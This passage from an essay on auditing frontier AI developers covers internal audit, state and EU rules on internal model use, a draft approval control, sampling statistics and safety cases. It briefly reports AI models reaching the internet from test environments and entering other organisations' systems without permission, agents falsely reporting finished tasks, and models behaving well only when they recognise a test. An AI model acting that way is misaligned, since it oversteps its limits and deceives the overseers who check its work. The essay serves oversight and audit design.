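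Such a team resembles the internal auditors at a bank, who work for the company but not for the managers they examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that internal auditors, alongside outside evaluations, could give a developer's board more confidence in the company's controls against catastrophic risks. Internal auditors can examine far more than an outside auditor can, but they are still first-party assessors, so the outside auditor should repeat some of their checks.

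The weak point of the January commitment is that the standards are internal, so the six companies could write standards of very different strictness. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards and best practices, which might produce a shared benchmark. A customer could judge that benchmark by checking whether it includes a requirement that one of the signatories might plausibly fail to meet.

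### Models that never leave the company

A developer's staff may use a model for months before customers do, and some models never go on sale. The main model in the break-in at Hugging Face was an internal prototype. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission.

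American state laws now cover internal use. According to Cooley, Illinois requires a developer's framework to provide for a risk review before significant internal use as well as before release. The framework must also cover the risk that a model used internally gets around human oversight. The developer must send the state summaries about internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. California's law, in force since January 2026, imposes similar duties. These laws require a review, but they let the developer decide who carries it out and what findings would block use or release.

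The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, calls for makers of the most capable models to assess risks throughout development, with lighter tests at points fixed in advance, such as a certain amount of computing power. It also calls for them to assign responsibility for managing risks and checking that work. The AI Act itself mainly covers models that companies place on the market. Its preamble suggests that a model may fall outside the rules if a company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

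### One control in full

The table shows a draft control for internal use. The numbers are illustrative, and a real standard-setter would need to consult developers and auditors about them.

| Element | Text of the control |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Nobody uses a new model for ordinary work until a person with no stake in the launch has accepted the risks in writing |
| Owner | The head of safety, or a named deputy. Nobody who built the model or needs it for a deadline may sign |
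| Trigger | More than 25 employees will get access to a new model, or the model will act without a person approving each step, or an approved model will get new permissions |
| Evidence | Safety test results for that exact version, a list of its permissions, a statement from the head of security, and a dated decision with reasons |
| Exception rule | The chief executive may allow urgent use by up to 50 named people for 14 days, and must tell the board's safety committee within a day. Nobody may renew the exception |
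| Auditor's test | List every model that ran on the company's computers during the year, and compare the date of first wider use with the date of approval. Repeat a sample of the safety tests |
| Failure | Any use without an approval or a valid exception is a deviation. It is a material weakness if the model had passed one of the company's danger thresholds, or if nobody had tested it |

The auditor starts from the computer records because a file of approvals from Lodestar's staff would list only approved models, and the auditor would never see a model that had skipped the procedure. The records should also come from the company's systems, not from an AI agent's own account of its work. Nannini and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not.

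The control could fail because of its design even if everyone followed it. Suppose the head of safety is formally outside the project but reports to the head of research, who sets her bonus. She then has good reason to sign. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis of the AI Act's rules on human oversight, in which Fink warns that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", taking the blame for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing. The auditor should therefore ask how long the head of safety had to read the evidence, and whether she has ever refused a launch or demanded changes. Forty approvals in a row, each within an hour, would suggest that the signature is a formality.

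The exception rule matters as much as the main rule, because people under pressure would break a control that allowed no exceptions and hide that they had done so. If the exception rule were too loose, they would claim that every launch was urgent. A short time limit and a report to the board allow exceptions while discouraging people from using them.

### What a clean sample proves

Auditors rarely check every record. Suppose Lodestar's staff made 20,000 requests last year to use stored model weights, each of which needed a manager's approval. The auditor draws 59 requests at random and finds that all of them were approved. If managers had failed to approve 5% of the requests, the chance of drawing 59 approved ones would be 0.95^59, or just under 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

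If none of n items fails, the highest failure rate that fits the evidence at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n for large samples.

| Items checked, with no failures | The failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

One failure among the 59 items would raise the limit to about 8%. With one failure, the auditor would have needed to test 93 items to keep the limit below 5%.

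A 5% failure rate may be good enough for a payment rule, because most unapproved payments are harmless and the company can recover from the others. That rate is far too high for a control against catastrophe, but a sample of 59 has only a 0.6% chance of including even one failure if the true rate is 1 in 10,000.

Lodestar could not produce a larger sample for some controls. If it approves 20 models a year for internal use, the auditor can check all 20 and establish exactly what happened. But 20 successes only support a failure rate below about 14% for future approvals. Collecting 30,000 cases at that pace would take 1,500 years, and the models and staff would change during that time.

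The calculation also assumes that failures happen at random, but people can choose when to bypass a control. A thief may wait for a night when the guard is away, and a manager may skip the approval for the most important launch. A random sample of ordinary days provides little evidence about such cases.

### Evidence about rare disasters

Adversarial tests deliberately create the difficult cases. With the board's permission, Lodestar's auditor could submit a launch request with one safety test missing, have a senior manager press for a quick signature, and see whether the head of safety refuses. The auditor could also hire intruders to try to copy the model weights. If they succeed, the control has a fault even if its record looks good, but a failed attempt shows only that this team could not copy the weights in the time it had.

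A safety case uses such evidence to support each step of a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Operators must explain why their installations are safe, rather than only completing an inspector's checklist.

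*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that its controls would prevent one, or that the model would behave well even if it could do harm. For very advanced systems, the developer might also rely on the judgement of other AI systems it has good reason to trust.

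An argument that combines test results can support failure rates too low to establish by sampling alone. Suppose a disaster at Lodestar requires three safeguards to fail together. Tests show that the first fails less than once in 100 times, the second less than once in 20 and the third less than once in 5. If the failures are independent, all three fail together less than once in 10,000 times. Lodestar would need 299, 59 and 14 clean tests to support the three rates. That is 372 in total, instead of the 30,000 needed to test the combined rate directly. The overall confidence would be somewhat below 95%, because any of the three estimates could be wrong.

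This result depends on the safeguards failing independently. If one cause can defeat all three, such as a rushed launch or a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, they could fail together almost once in 100 times. That is a hundred times worse, but the results of the 372 tests would look just as good. The auditor should therefore spend more time looking for shared causes of failure than counting successful tests.

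Developers can also produce safety cases as a formality, without seriously looking for dangers. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A benchmark could guard against this by requiring someone outside the project to write the best argument against the safety case, and by requiring the developer to state in advance which discoveries would cancel its approval. An auditor could verify that both were done, even if it could not certify the safety case's conclusion.

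### Processes, outcomes, rules and principles

A benchmark can prescribe processes or outcomes, much as a product standard can prescribe a design or a level of performance. Outcomes are better evidence where someone can measure them. When Autischer and colleagues tested their emotion recognition software, they found a fault in its confidence scores that they had not found in the documents. The benchmark should likewise require Lodestar to withstand skilled testers' attempts to steal its model weights, but let it choose its own security measures.

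Catastrophic outcomes can't be measured until it is too late, so the benchmark has to require sensible processes, but it can still connect those processes to results. Whenever a fault appears in a deployed model, Lodestar could record whether the tests before approval should have caught it. If the number of missed faults rises, the approval process is getting worse, even if staff complete all the required paperwork.

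Fixed rules are easy to audit but also easy to get around. Enron could keep some of its partnerships out of its accounts if outside investors put up at least 3% of the money, so it designed partnerships around that threshold. Similarly, a developer could avoid a rule that applies above 25 users by giving a model to only 24. A principle such as "require approval for any use that could cause serious harm" has no numerical threshold to exploit, but two auditors may reach different conclusions when they apply it to the same launch.

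The benchmark needs fixed rules for matters of fact, such as who signed, when, and for which version, and principles for matters of judgement, such as whether the tests were hard enough. The drafted control could keep its limit of 25 users and also require approval for models with fewer users if their use could cause comparable harm. The company would then have to explain why it did not require approval for the model with 24 users.

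Thresholds will need frequent revision, because a test for dangerous capabilities that is difficult for this year's models may be trivial for next year's. If the thresholds are in an annex, the standard-setter can update them every few months without reopening the principles. Developers should help to write the annex, since they know the most about the models. The SEC's condition for financial frameworks would be a sensible safeguard here too. It requires the body that sets the framework to consult the public, and it bars a company from choosing a framework it wrote itself.
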